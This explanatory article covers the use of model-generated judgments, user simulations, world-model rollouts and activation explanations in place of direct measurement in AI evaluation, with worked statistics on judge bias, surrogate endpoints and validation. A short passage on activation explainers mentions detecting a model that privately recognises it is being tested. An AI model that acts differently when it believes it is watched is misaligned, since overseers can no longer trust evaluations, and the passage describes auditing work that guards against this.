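# Using model-generated judgments, simulations and predictions in place of direct measurement in AI evaluation

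## What a model-generated readout is and what it replaces

Evaluating an AI system means measuring how well, or how safely, it does something. Direct measurement is often slow, expensive or impossible, and developers then use a second AI model to produce a substitute. Suppose a company's assistant has answered 1,000 questions about medicines, but pharmacists have time to grade only 100 of the answers. The company gives all 1,000 to a language model with a marking guide. The model marks 660 as correct, and the company reports that its assistant is right 66% of the time.

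That 66% is a *readout*, a model's output that people use as if it were a measurement. The *generator* is the model that produced it, here the grading model. The readout replaces the *reference measurement*, here the pharmacists' verdict. The 100 answers with both verdicts form the *labelled sample*, and the company can see how often the grading model is wrong only in that sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as typical and points out that the small sample alone gives a noisy estimate, while the large set alone gives a biased one.

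The company can accept some wrong grades from the model as long as 66% is close to the figure the pharmacists would have reached if they had graded all 1,000 answers.

### The main kinds of readout

The grading model in the example is a *judge*, a language model that grades the outputs of an AI system. Developers use judges instead of human annotators to grade factual accuracy and code quality and to detect harmful content (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*). Some judges mark one answer at a time as right or wrong, while others pick the better of two. Developers use them to save money and to handle the volume of material. Language models now write many of the test questions as well as the answers, and Chen and colleagues note that people cannot feasibly check every question-answer pair.

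Testing a customer-service agent, an AI system that talks with customers and changes bookings or orders on request, also requires a customer. In τ-bench, a widely used test with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, a language model plays that role. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes how the simulated user receives instructions with a goal, such as returning an order, and converses with the agent, which works in a database and must follow company policy. A program, rather than a judge, then compares the final state of the database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent's replies contained the required information. The model-generated part is the customer's half of the conversation, and the readout is the agent's success rate with this simulated customer.

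The reference measurement here is the agent's success rate with real customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) explains that researchers can obtain it by replacing the simulator with people and keeping the agent and the scoring the same. But people are slower and cost more, and developers now also use simulated users in training, where an agent needs many conversations. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a possible failure in which the simulator's text includes a phone number before the agent has asked for it, so the task no longer tests whether the agent would have asked.

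For robots, the readout replaces a physical trial. A robot policy is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. To test one directly, someone has to run the robot, put every object back and run it again. *ProWorld* (2026) attributes the cost of such trials to robot time and these repeated resets. A *world model* predicts what the robot's cameras would show after given actions. Evaluators start it from real camera images. The policy chooses a movement, the world model generates the next images, and the two alternate until the episode ends. Evaluators call the resulting video a rollout.

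Safety is a reason to simulate robot trials, as well as cost. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind wanted to test whether policies respect common-sense rules, for instance that plastic does not belong on a stove and that broken glass should not stay on the floor. Building such scenes for real can endanger the robot, its surroundings and the people nearby. In the team's tests of ordinary tasks, the generated videos replaced only the physical trials, and people still watched each video and scored it as a success or a failure.

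Some readouts replace a measurement that nobody knows how to make. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output, and these mean nothing to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a model to turn an activation into a paragraph of English. The models in *Activation Oracles* (2025) also explain activations, which come from the model under audit or from versions of it that were trained further. Researchers can use such explanations to find out whether a model represents its situation as a test when its answer doesn't include this. They can't check such a finding directly because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put it, the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. Researchers can check only part of an explanation,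 such as its claims about the text the model had just processed, and some of those claims are false.

One example of a model-generated readout comes from neuroscience. TRIBE v2, a model from Meta, takes video, sound or text and predicts what functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scan that tracks brain activity through blood flow, would record from people exposed to it. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) says this lets neuroscientists test theories without human subjects. *Neurological Plausibility of AI-Generated Music for Commercial Environments* (2026) uses the predictions to evaluate music from a generative model. It recommends them when new brain imaging is infeasible or when researchers want an estimate before paying for an experiment.

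### Random and systematic error

Suppose that pharmacists, given enough time, would find 60% of the assistant's 1,000 answers correct. If they grade only 100 answers drawn at random, their result will fall between about 50% and 70% in 95% of such samples. This variation is random error, which is about as likely to make the result too high as too low. It shrinks slowly as the sample grows, since halving it takes four times as many answers.

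Now suppose the judge is lenient and reports 66% on average where the truth is 60%. On a sample of 1,000 answers, its result will usually fall between 63% and 69%. That range is much narrower than the pharmacists' range, but it excludes the true value. With 100,000 answers, the result would usually fall between 65.7% and 66.3%. More readouts do not reduce the leniency, because it is a systematic error. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, writes of product teams testing changes with a biased judge that more tasks "merely make the biased estimate more precise". Running the judge several times on each answer does not remove the bias either, because repetition averages out only the variation between runs, not an error they all share.

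This matters more for model-generated readouts than for most measurements because readouts are cheap. A team can push the random error close to zero for very little money, but the resulting narrow error bar leaves out systematic error, which is common. Chen and colleagues note that language-model judges tend to give homogenized verdicts and to avoid the extreme categories of a scale, and averaging more verdicts removes neither tendency.

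A team cannot tell from the kind of generator whether its estimates will be too high or too low. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the world model ranked eight robot policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. *ProWorld* warns that a world model's hallucinations can inflate the estimated success rate and hide real failures.

### How a judge's errors change the reported rate

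For a judge that marks answers as right or wrong, two numbers describe the systematic error completely. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly correct answers that the judge accepts. *Specificity* is the share of truly wrong answers that it rejects. The answers a judge accepts are then of two sorts, correct ones that it recognised and wrong ones that it let through, and adding them up gives an identity:

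judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Lee and colleagues illustrate it with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.9 and whose specificity is 0.7. It wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten and wrongly accepts three wrong answers in ten. For 1,000 answers, the identity gives these average results:

| Truly correct answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reported rate |
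|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 240 | 42% |
| 600 | 540 | 120 | 66% |
| 750 | 675 | 75 | 75% |
| 900 | 810 | 30 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 90% |

The row with 600 correct answers is the company's case. The judge rejects 60 correct answers and accepts 120 wrong ones, and the surplus of 60 makes the reported score six points too high. At a true rate of 75%, the two kinds of mistake are equally numerous, so the reported score is exactly right even though the judge has misgraded 150 answers. Above 75%, there are few wrong answers to accept and many correct ones to reject, so the judge understates the result and would give a flawless assistant 90%.

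Whether a judge is lenient or strict therefore depends on what it is grading. With the same two error rates, a judge can overstate the results of a weak system and understate those of a strong one. The crossover point depends on the balance between the error rates. A judge that accepts fewer bad answers but rejects more good ones would start understating results at a lower true rate.

*Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, summarises how much information a judge's verdicts carry. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.6 for the judge in the table. Rearranging the identity shows that the judged rate equals J times the true rate, plus a constant, which is one minus the specificity. So if the assistant's true rate rises by ten points and the error rates of the judge in the table stay the same, the judged rate rises by only six. When J is 0, the judge accepts wrong answers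 as often as correct ones, and the judged rate does not change with the true rate. For example, a judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its judged rate is 100% for any system.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) traces the index, J, to Peirce in 1884 and Youden in 1950. The identity is standard in medicine, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Fiedler also found that J can be low in ordinary AI evaluations. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers that two smaller models had given to mathematics and biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. For the lowest value, the 95% confidence interval included zero, so the data could not rule out that the verdicts carried no information.

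That lowest value came from Mistral Large grading biology answers by the model Gemma 3. On the biology answers of the other model, Qwen 2.5, the same judge reached 0.38. The identity is only bookkeeping, and it holds for any set of answers as long as the sensitivity and specificity are the ones that apply to that set. Trouble starts when a team measures the two numbers on one set and assumes that they hold for another. (Where they do hold, the team can run the identity backwards and recover the true rate.)

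### Errors in the reference

All of this arithmetic treats the reference measurement as the truth. Experts make mistakes too, and so do answer keys.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, with solutions, from specialists. They decided against using a language model as a judge because having it compare formulas "introduces an extraneous source of error", and instead adapted the problems so that the answers could be compared as numbers. The specialists' solutions were still a source of error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several problems, but going back to the specialists revealed subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every disputed case, and its score with web access was 49 out of 50.

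*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists audited six physics benchmarks and recorded whether each apparent failure came from a wrong answer by the model, a grader that rejected a correct answer, or a defective question or reference solution. Of the 152 cases they examined on the three benchmarks built from public exercises and examinations, only four were the model's fault. Faulty questions were overrepresented in this sample because the auditors chose questions on which every attempt by one strong model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had failed. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Some of that rise came from the change in the question set, which kept only 116 of the original 202 questions.

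A measurement made without a model is not automatically better. On two of those three public-source benchmarks, most of the errors came from the grader, which was a fixed set of rules. It once gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6·P/18, which is the same quantity. Ansari and colleagues used a language-model judge for the corrected scores.

Mistakes in the reference labels also distort the judge's measured accuracy. Suppose a perfect judge grades 1,000 answers, 600 of them correct, and the experts mislabel a random 5% of each group. They mark 30 correct answers as wrong and 20 wrong answers as correct. The judge then accepts 570 of the 590 answers the experts call correct and rejects 380 of the 410 they call wrong. Its measured sensitivity is 0.97, its specificity is 0.93, and its J is 0.89, although all three should be 1.

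In other fields the reference is noisy rather than mistaken. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) compared both the predictions of a model, TRIBE v2, and individual people's scans with a group's average brain response. The predictions were closer to the average than most of the individual scans were. On the dataset with the clearest signal, the predictions' correlation with the group average was near 0.4, about twice the median person's. One person's scan contains noise and personal quirks that averaging smooths away, so a laboratory that checked the model against a single scan could mistake a good prediction for a poor one.

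## Deciding what the readout has to predict

Even with a flawless reference, a judge can be good enough for one use and not for another. When 750 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 675 correct answers and 75 wrong ones. The total is still 750, so the company could safely publish that score. But it could not use the same verdicts to decide which answers patients see, because they would see the 75 wrong ones.

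A readout is valid for a particular claim, so a team has to choose the claim before it can gather evidence for it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) traces failures in the evaluation of deployed AI systems to this step. People use data collected for one purpose as evidence for something else, and this can happen even when the data is accurate.

### Four claims about a readout

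Schultzberg, of Spotify, separates four claims people make about evaluations, using a customer-support agent as the example. A judge marks whether each reply correctly resolves the customer's problem under company policy. But the company's goal is for the problem to stay solved, with no handover to a human and no new contact within seven days.

| Claim | What has to match | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
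| Agreement on single outputs | The judge's verdict and an expert's verdict on the same reply | Replies graded by both |
| Ranking of systems | The order of several agents by judged score and by a trusted measure | Both measures for every agent |
| Mediation within a trial | A change's whole effect on customers and the part that runs through the readout | A randomised trial with a verdict and an outcome for each customer |
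| Prediction across changes | The shift in judged score and the shift in the real outcome | Many past changes, each with both shifts |

Most teams check how often model judges agree with human labels on single outputs. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank did this for an agent that handles questions about card deliveries. Three analysts labelled conversations, and the team automatically tuned the judges' instructions against those labels. On held-out examples, the judges matched the analysts' majority verdict 73% to 89% of the time, depending on the criterion. A match rate like this supports decisions about individual conversations, but it doesn't establish that customers will be happier with a version of the agent that fails fewer checks.

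A claim about how models rank has to specify who writes the prompts. A benchmark gives every model the same prompts, while in live use people adapt their prompts to the model they are using. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) proves that benchmark and live evaluations therefore converge on different quantities as samples grow, and that they may favour different models.

Mediation means that a change affects the outcome only through the readout. Teams usually can't check this offline, because the judge grades replies to stored test questions while the outcomes come from live customers. No customer therefore has both a grade and an outcome.

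Prediction across changes matters when a team rewrites a prompt or swaps the underlying model, sees the judged score rise by three points, and wants to know whether more problems will stay solved. The direct way to find out is an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or new version. To skip the test, the team needs what Schultzberg calls *trial-level surrogacy*, meaning that shifts in the readout predict shifts in the real outcome across a class of changes.

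### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

The term *surrogate endpoint* comes from clinical trials, where the outcome researchers care about can take many years to observe. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of that outcome. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, about 13 years pass before a fifth of patients have died, but only about six before a fifth have relapsed or died, so researchers would like to use relapse or death as a surrogate for death.

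Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a strict standard. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Prentice turned this into a criterion that researchers can check against data. With T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, it is roughly

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

The criterion requires that, once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, the treatment the patient received gives no further information about the outcome. The surrogate must also be related to the outcome, or the criterion would be meaningless.

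For Prentice, a surrogate is valid only for a particular set of treatments. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates and pointed to a large prevention trial in which blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol changed but deaths from heart disease did not differ as expected.

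Later work added a test at the level of whole trials. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) contrast the patient and trial levels using pathological complete response. This means that a pathologist finds no invasive tumour in the tissue removed at surgery after drug treatment. Breast cancer patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse and other such events seen in other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). But across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on complete response explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on event-free survival. Disease-free survival was a much better surrogate for overall survival in HER2-positive disease. Across eight trials, a treatment's effect on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival.

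Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a marker can track survival and still fail to predict a treatment's effect on survival. A drug may affect survival in ways the marker doesn't capture, such as through lethal side effects. Doctors may change a patient's treatment after seeing the marker. And patients with milder disease tend to do well on both the marker and survival, whatever treatment they get. The last reason also applies to the support agent. Easy questions are more likely than hard ones to get good verdicts and to stay solved, so verdicts and outcomes will correlate across conversations even if raising the judged score does nothing for customers.

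A surrogate can also become less predictive over time. In ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, from a time when patients had only one family of drugs to turn to next, the effect of treatment on time to disease progression explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained 46%.

### The surrogate paradox

In the worst case, the surrogate improves and the patients get worse. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 live conversations with each version of the support agent:

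| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the judge passes | 600 | 700 |
| Problems solved among these | 480 (80%) | 490 (70%) |
| Conversations the judge fails | 400 | 300 |
| Problems solved among these | 160 (40%) | 90 (30%) |
| All problems solved | 640 (64%) | 580 (58%) |

The new version's judged score is ten points higher, but it solves fewer problems. In both versions, conversations that pass end well far more often than those that fail. But among conversations with the same verdict, the share that end well is ten points lower in the new version, perhaps because it writes long, thorough replies that the judge likes and customers stop reading. Moving 100 conversations from "fail" to "pass" recovers only four of those points.

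*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a similar case involving a drug for arrhythmias (irregular heartbeats). The drug reduced arrhythmias, which were associated with cardiac death, and regulators approved it. Follow-up trials then found that it increased the risk of cardiac death.

A surrogate can mislead even when an experiment has shown that improving it *causes* better outcomes, rather than merely correlating with them, according to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016). Suppose that 70 of 100 customers solve their problem only if the reply includes step-by-step instructions, while the other 30 find such lists off-putting and solve it only without them. Giving instructions to everyone rather than to no one raises the number solved from 30 to 70, so instructions help on average. If a new version adds instructions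 for just those 30 customers, the share of replies with instructions rises by 30 points, but all 30 stop solving their problem.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher surrogate values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not push the surrogate down anywhere in its range, and among patients with the same surrogate value, the treated must do at least as well as the untreated. The new support agent breaks the last condition. A team can check that condition only by measuring real outcomes under the new version, which it was hoping to avoid.

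The paradox may be rare in practice. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, most of whom said that a change's short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. In one exception, Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and ad farms in its ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. The experts' experience is only weak reassurance about model judges, because many of their surrogates are early readings of the same metric, such as visits in the first week, while a language model's opinion of a reply is much further from the outcome.

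### Mediation and prediction are independent

Meeting Prentice's criterion does not guarantee that a readout will predict the effects of new changes, even though the criterion looks like the stronger requirement. Schultzberg constructs a counterexample in each direction, proving that neither property implies the other.

In one case, every change affects the outcome only through the readout, so Prentice's criterion holds for each change. Each change raises the readout by either 1 or 2 points. The effect of each readout point on the outcome varies between changes so that the outcome always moves by exactly one point, and a coin toss decides whether it moves up or down. A team that sees the readout rise by 2 therefore faces the same 50% chance of harm as a team that never checks the readout.

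In the other case, every change has the same effect on the readout as on the outcome, so the readout predicts the effect of each change perfectly. But each individual's readout contains noise, and the outcome contains separate noise. Two users can have the same readout because one got the better version and noise raised the other's readout. The one with the better version will have a better outcome on average, so knowing the version adds information about the outcome beyond what the readout provides, and Prentice's criterion fails.

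### Learning from past changes

To establish trial-level surrogacy, a team collects past changes for which it has both an evaluation result and an A/B test, and looks at how closely the two effects move together. Noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the judged score have a variance of 4 across changes and the measurement noise adds 1. The *reliability*, the share of the observed variation that is real, is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. The true online effects have a variance of 0.09 and the noise of a typical A/B test adds another 0.09, for a reliability of 0.5. If the squared correlation between the true effects is 0.6, the team will see

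0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

It would conclude that the evaluation explains about a quarter of the variation in online effects when it really explains 60%.

A squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. Independent noise doesn't change the covariance on average, but it inflates both variances, which lowers the estimate. The team can correct for this by estimating the noise in each result from its standard error and subtracting it from the variances before dividing. Schultzberg simulated histories of 200 changes with a true squared correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as signal. The uncorrected estimates averaged about 0.13 and the corrected ones about 0.53.

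The evaluation and the A/B test must use separate data for this to work. If the judge grades the same conversations that the experiment measures, their errors tend to be correlated, and that correlation looks like a real relationship. With an error correlation of 0.5, a true value of 0.6 came out as 0.98.

Schultzberg then uses the corrected relationship to decide whether to ship a change (release it without a live test), kill it or test it. Suppose the team accepts a 10% risk that a shipped change fails to help. In the example, the average change raises the judged score by 0.5 points and the resolution rate by 0.05, and each further point of judged score predicts about 0.09 points of resolution. Actual effects vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. To keep the risk at 10%, the predicted gain must be 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.28 points,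 which requires a judged gain of 2.94 points. The team ships changes above that threshold (14% of them), kills those below −3.02 (6%) and runs A/B tests on the other 80%. If the true squared correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the shipping threshold would rise to 4.84 points and fewer than 3% of changes would reach it.

These figures assume that effects follow a bell curve and that new changes resemble the old ones. In a simulation where one change in five followed a different, weaker relationship without being detected, 26% of the shipped changes failed to help, instead of the predicted 10%. The rule also needs a judge that errs equally on both versions, since otherwise a judged gain can actually be a loss. A team that ships without testing also stops collecting the outcomes that would reveal a failure.

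Pooling different kinds of change can also misstate how well an evaluation predicts each kind. Schultzberg simulated prompt edits, which the evaluation predicted well (0.72), and model swaps, which it barely predicted at all (0.02). The pooled figure was 0.27. At a nominal risk of 5%, the pooled rule was wrong about 10.6% of the model swaps shipped under it. Two kinds of change can even have a pooled squared correlation of 0.81 when the correlation within each is zero, because one kind scores higher on both measures. For the same reason, a benchmark's success at ranking models is a poor guide to how well it predicts the effects of small changes in one product. Models of very different ability spread out widely on both measures, and that spread alone can produce a high correlation.

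Schultzberg tried the full procedure on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the real outcome was the share who clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the squared correlation between the two was 0.023, even after correction. Noise doesn't explain the weak relationship, since the reliabilities were 0.93 and 0.74. The threshold for shipping a change was a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the rule sent every change to a live test. This result isn't evidence against judges in general, because this one rated clarity and the outcome was clicks. It shows that the rule can stop changes from shipping when a precise readout measures the wrong thing.

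### Teams with few past changes

Hardly anyone has 200 comparable changes with a live test for each. Even the 183 headline changes fell into ten classes of 9 to 27, too few to draw conclusions about any single class. Small histories are also risky. In Schultzberg's simulations, 20% of histories of 100 changes produced a rule that exceeded the 5% target, as did 6% of histories of 400. Medical statisticians face the same difficulty. In simulations for *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory*, with five trials of 300 patients each and a true trial-level value of 0.90, the typical 95% interval ran from 0.50 to 1.00.

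The objection holds for most teams and limits what they can claim. Sigerson and colleagues usefully distinguish learning a surrogate from experiments, which takes many of them, from testing an existing surrogate, for which even a few long experiments are valuable. Those experiments should involve the same kind of change the team will later decide on, because a surrogate that works for changes to notifications could mislead badly about changes to ranking.

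Nubank deployed about ten versions of its card-delivery agent and compared each one's drop in judged failures with its gain in customer satisfaction. The two versions with the largest drops, of roughly 20 to 25 points, gained 37 points in satisfaction, and one with almost no drop gained almost nothing. Lower failure rates therefore went with happier customers over this series of changes to this agent. This evidence is too limited to support the conclusion in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that teams can iterate offline knowing that improvements will carry over. Later versions built on earlier ones, so they aren't independent trials. The team had also already used the judges to screen out unpromising versions, so the history lacks the cases where a bad score might have gone with a good result.

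Another option is a surrogate closer to the outcome. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 200 A/B tests at Netflix to check whether 14 days of data on a metric would lead to the same conclusions as 63 days. The conclusions matched about 95% of the time, but of the changes that the 63-day data supported launching, the 14-day data supported only 65% to 79%. If two weeks of data on real behaviour miss that many good changes, a judge's score with no track record shouldn't be enough to decide a launch.

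A team with no usable history can still report how often its judge agrees with experts and use the judge to choose which changes to test first. But the team shouldn't claim that a higher judged score means a better product.

### Writing the claim down

A team can avoid most of these mix-ups by writing four things down before it collects any readouts.

1. The target: the reference measurement, in enough detail that someone could carry it out. "Resolved" might mean that the customer said thank you, or that nobody had to contact the company again within seven days.
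2. The population: which users, prompts and versions of the system the claim covers and, for a claim about changes, which kinds of change. When Netflix evaluated a new decision metric, it used 123 past tests that resembled the future tests it wanted to inform, as *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes. The team should fix these boundaries before it looks at the correlation, since a convenient grouping can create one.
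3. The decision, and the claim it depends on. Blocking bad answers requires agreement on single outputs. Choosing between two suppliers requires a correct ranking, and releasing a change without a live test requires prediction across changes.
4. The tolerable error, in the units of the decision: a success rate within three points of the experts' figure, say, or at most one shipped change in ten that fails to help. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that no accuracy threshold fits every use, because the right one depends on how serious the errors are, whom they affect, whether anyone can undo them and what the alternatives are. A wrong reply about a card delivery costs the customer a second message, while a wrong dose can't be taken back. If the readout can't meet the limit, the team needs the reference measurement for that decision.

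## Checking a readout against held-out measurements

Once a team has written down its claim, it has to collect a labelled sample that could prove the claim wrong. A sample can't do that if it is tiny, comes from a single system or overlaps with the examples the team used to improve the judge.

### Drawing items at random

The team should draw the items at random from the full set it wants to report on. If the pharmacists in the first example graded only the 100 shortest answers because those are quick to read, they would miss any mistakes the judge makes on long answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends drawing a separate random sample for each system when comparing systems. If all the systems answered the same questions, the experts should instead grade every system's answer to each sampled question.

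Arawjo sets a target of at least 30 labels per system and a minimum of 15. That is enough to start correcting a judge's scores but too few to establish how good the judge is. A judge that misgrades one answer in ten has a 4% chance of matching all 30 labels. Even 100 labels give imprecise estimates. If the judge accepts 54 of 60 correct answers and rejects 28 of 40 wrong ones, the 95% intervals are about 0.80 to 0.95 for sensitivity and 0.55 to 0.82 for specificity.

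### Keeping tuning data out of the test

Developers usually revise a judge's instructions several times, and each revision fits the judge more closely to the examples they looked at, so those examples can't then be used to test it. Arawjo counts even informal changes as contamination, such as adjusting the prompt after glancing at a few disagreements.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a large gap for a judge that rated the quality of software directories from 1 to 5. The judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 54 include the 15, as Wahi's description implies, the judge matched just 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because engineers set the reference scores for the 15 directories and a model set them for the rest.

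The held-out set also has to be large enough that one or two cases can't change the result much. In Wahi's largest suite, a program rewrote the prompt of a contract-review agent using 81 cases, with another 19 held out. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases and 10.5 points on the held-out ones, and Wahi takes the similar gains as evidence that the improvement generalises. But a rise of 10.5 points on 19 cases means only two more passes. Wahi's other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case could move the result by 12.5 to 25 points.

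### Holding out systems, tasks and populations

New items from a familiar system are an easy test. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in AI agents, people checked the judge on 300 answers, all from GPT-5.2, and it was right on 92.67% of them. This doesn't establish that the judge is equally accurate on other systems, which is what a benchmark needs. Equal accuracy shouldn't be assumed, since Fiedler's judge was far less informative about one model's biology answers than about another's.

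If the claim covers future models, the team should keep every answer from at least one model out of the tuning data and then test the judge on that model. If it covers new tasks, the team should hold out at least one task in the same way. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared language models with people who had scored images of skin lesions. All the models did well enough to replace a person on questions about colour, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders in the same images. A team that had validated its judge only on colour would have been wrong to trust it on shape.

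### Measuring how far people agree

Experts disagree with each other, so a judge's agreement with them means little unless it is compared with how often they agree among themselves. The team therefore needs at least two people to label the same items independently. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers applied the same marking criteria to a sample of answers and agreed on 94.5% of 200 verdicts. The judge agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% and with the other on 87%, so it disagreed with each reviewer about twice as often as they disagreed with each other.

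*QuArch* (2025), a benchmark of questions about computer architecture, compares its model judge with human experts in a way that favors the judge. Two experts graded each of 925 answers, and a third settled disagreements. The judge matched the resulting consensus 89.4% of the time, which *QuArch* treats as comparable to the 90.9% rate at which pairs of experts agreed with each other. But a consensus is less noisy than one person's opinion. If the third expert always sided with one of the first two, those two matched the consensus about 95.5% of the time on average. That figure overstates the experts' accuracy because their own votes formed the consensus. A fair comparison would score each expert against a consensus formed without that expert's vote.

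Human raters sometimes agree so closely that noise in their ratings can't explain a judge's errors. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. Any large gap between a judge's ratings and theirs is very likely due to error in the judge's ratings.

### Reporting error by subgroup

An average can hide a group on which the judge fails. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, tested whether language models could replace one of the people who had rated conversations for safety. The raters belonged to 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models qualified when the test pooled all the raters, but only one qualified in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Groups of items need the same check as groups of people, since accurate and misleading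 predictions can cancel out in a pooled figure, as Xu and Sun (2026) point out in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*

Almost every report should give the judge's agreement with experts separately for questions that the judge can answer itself and questions that it can't. *No Free Labels* (2025) used human correctness labels on 1,200 responses and found that language models' ability to grade a response depended strongly on whether they could answer the question. Good overall agreement could hide poor grading on the questions they couldn't answer. For example, if a judge can answer 80% of the questions, and agrees with experts on 95% of the responses to those but only 60% of the responses to the rest, its overall agreement is still 88%. These grading errors matter most when the system under test is stronger than the judge, because the system's additional correct answers are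 to questions that the judge gets wrong.

*No Free Labels* recommends giving the judge a correct answer written by a person. This helps only if the judge uses it, and judges become less reliable when the reference contradicts what they learned in training. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that many models at the time sometimes misgraded answers that matched the reference word for word. A team can easily check a judge for this error by having it grade the reference answers.

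### What agreement statistics show and hide

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but a judge that accepts every answer scores 90% when 90% of the answers are correct.

*Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept their overall rate of accepting answers:

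kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Take the earlier judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 60% of the answers are correct, it accepts 66% and agrees with the experts on 82%. Chance agreement is 0.60 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.34, or about 53%, so kappa is 0.62. The same judge gets different statistics on stronger systems:

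| Truly correct answers | Percent agreement | Kappa | Error in the reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 0.62 | +6 points |
| 75% | 85% | 0.60 | none |
| 90% | 88% | 0.47 | −6 points |

Percent agreement rises down the table while kappa falls, although the judge hasn't changed. Neither tracks the error in the score the team will publish.

Both statistics also omit the direction of the mistakes. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about legislation, a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, a kappa of about 0.74. But 10.8% of all answers were accepted by the raters and rejected by the judge, while only 0.9% were rejected by the raters and accepted by the judge. The judge therefore marked 62.1% of the answers correct, while the raters marked 72.0% correct.

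For rating scales, researchers often report a *correlation*, which measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the experts'. A judge that scores every item one point higher than the experts do still has a perfect correlation of 1. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, is lowered by such a shift, but Arawjo notes that it can remain high when a judge is systematically biased.

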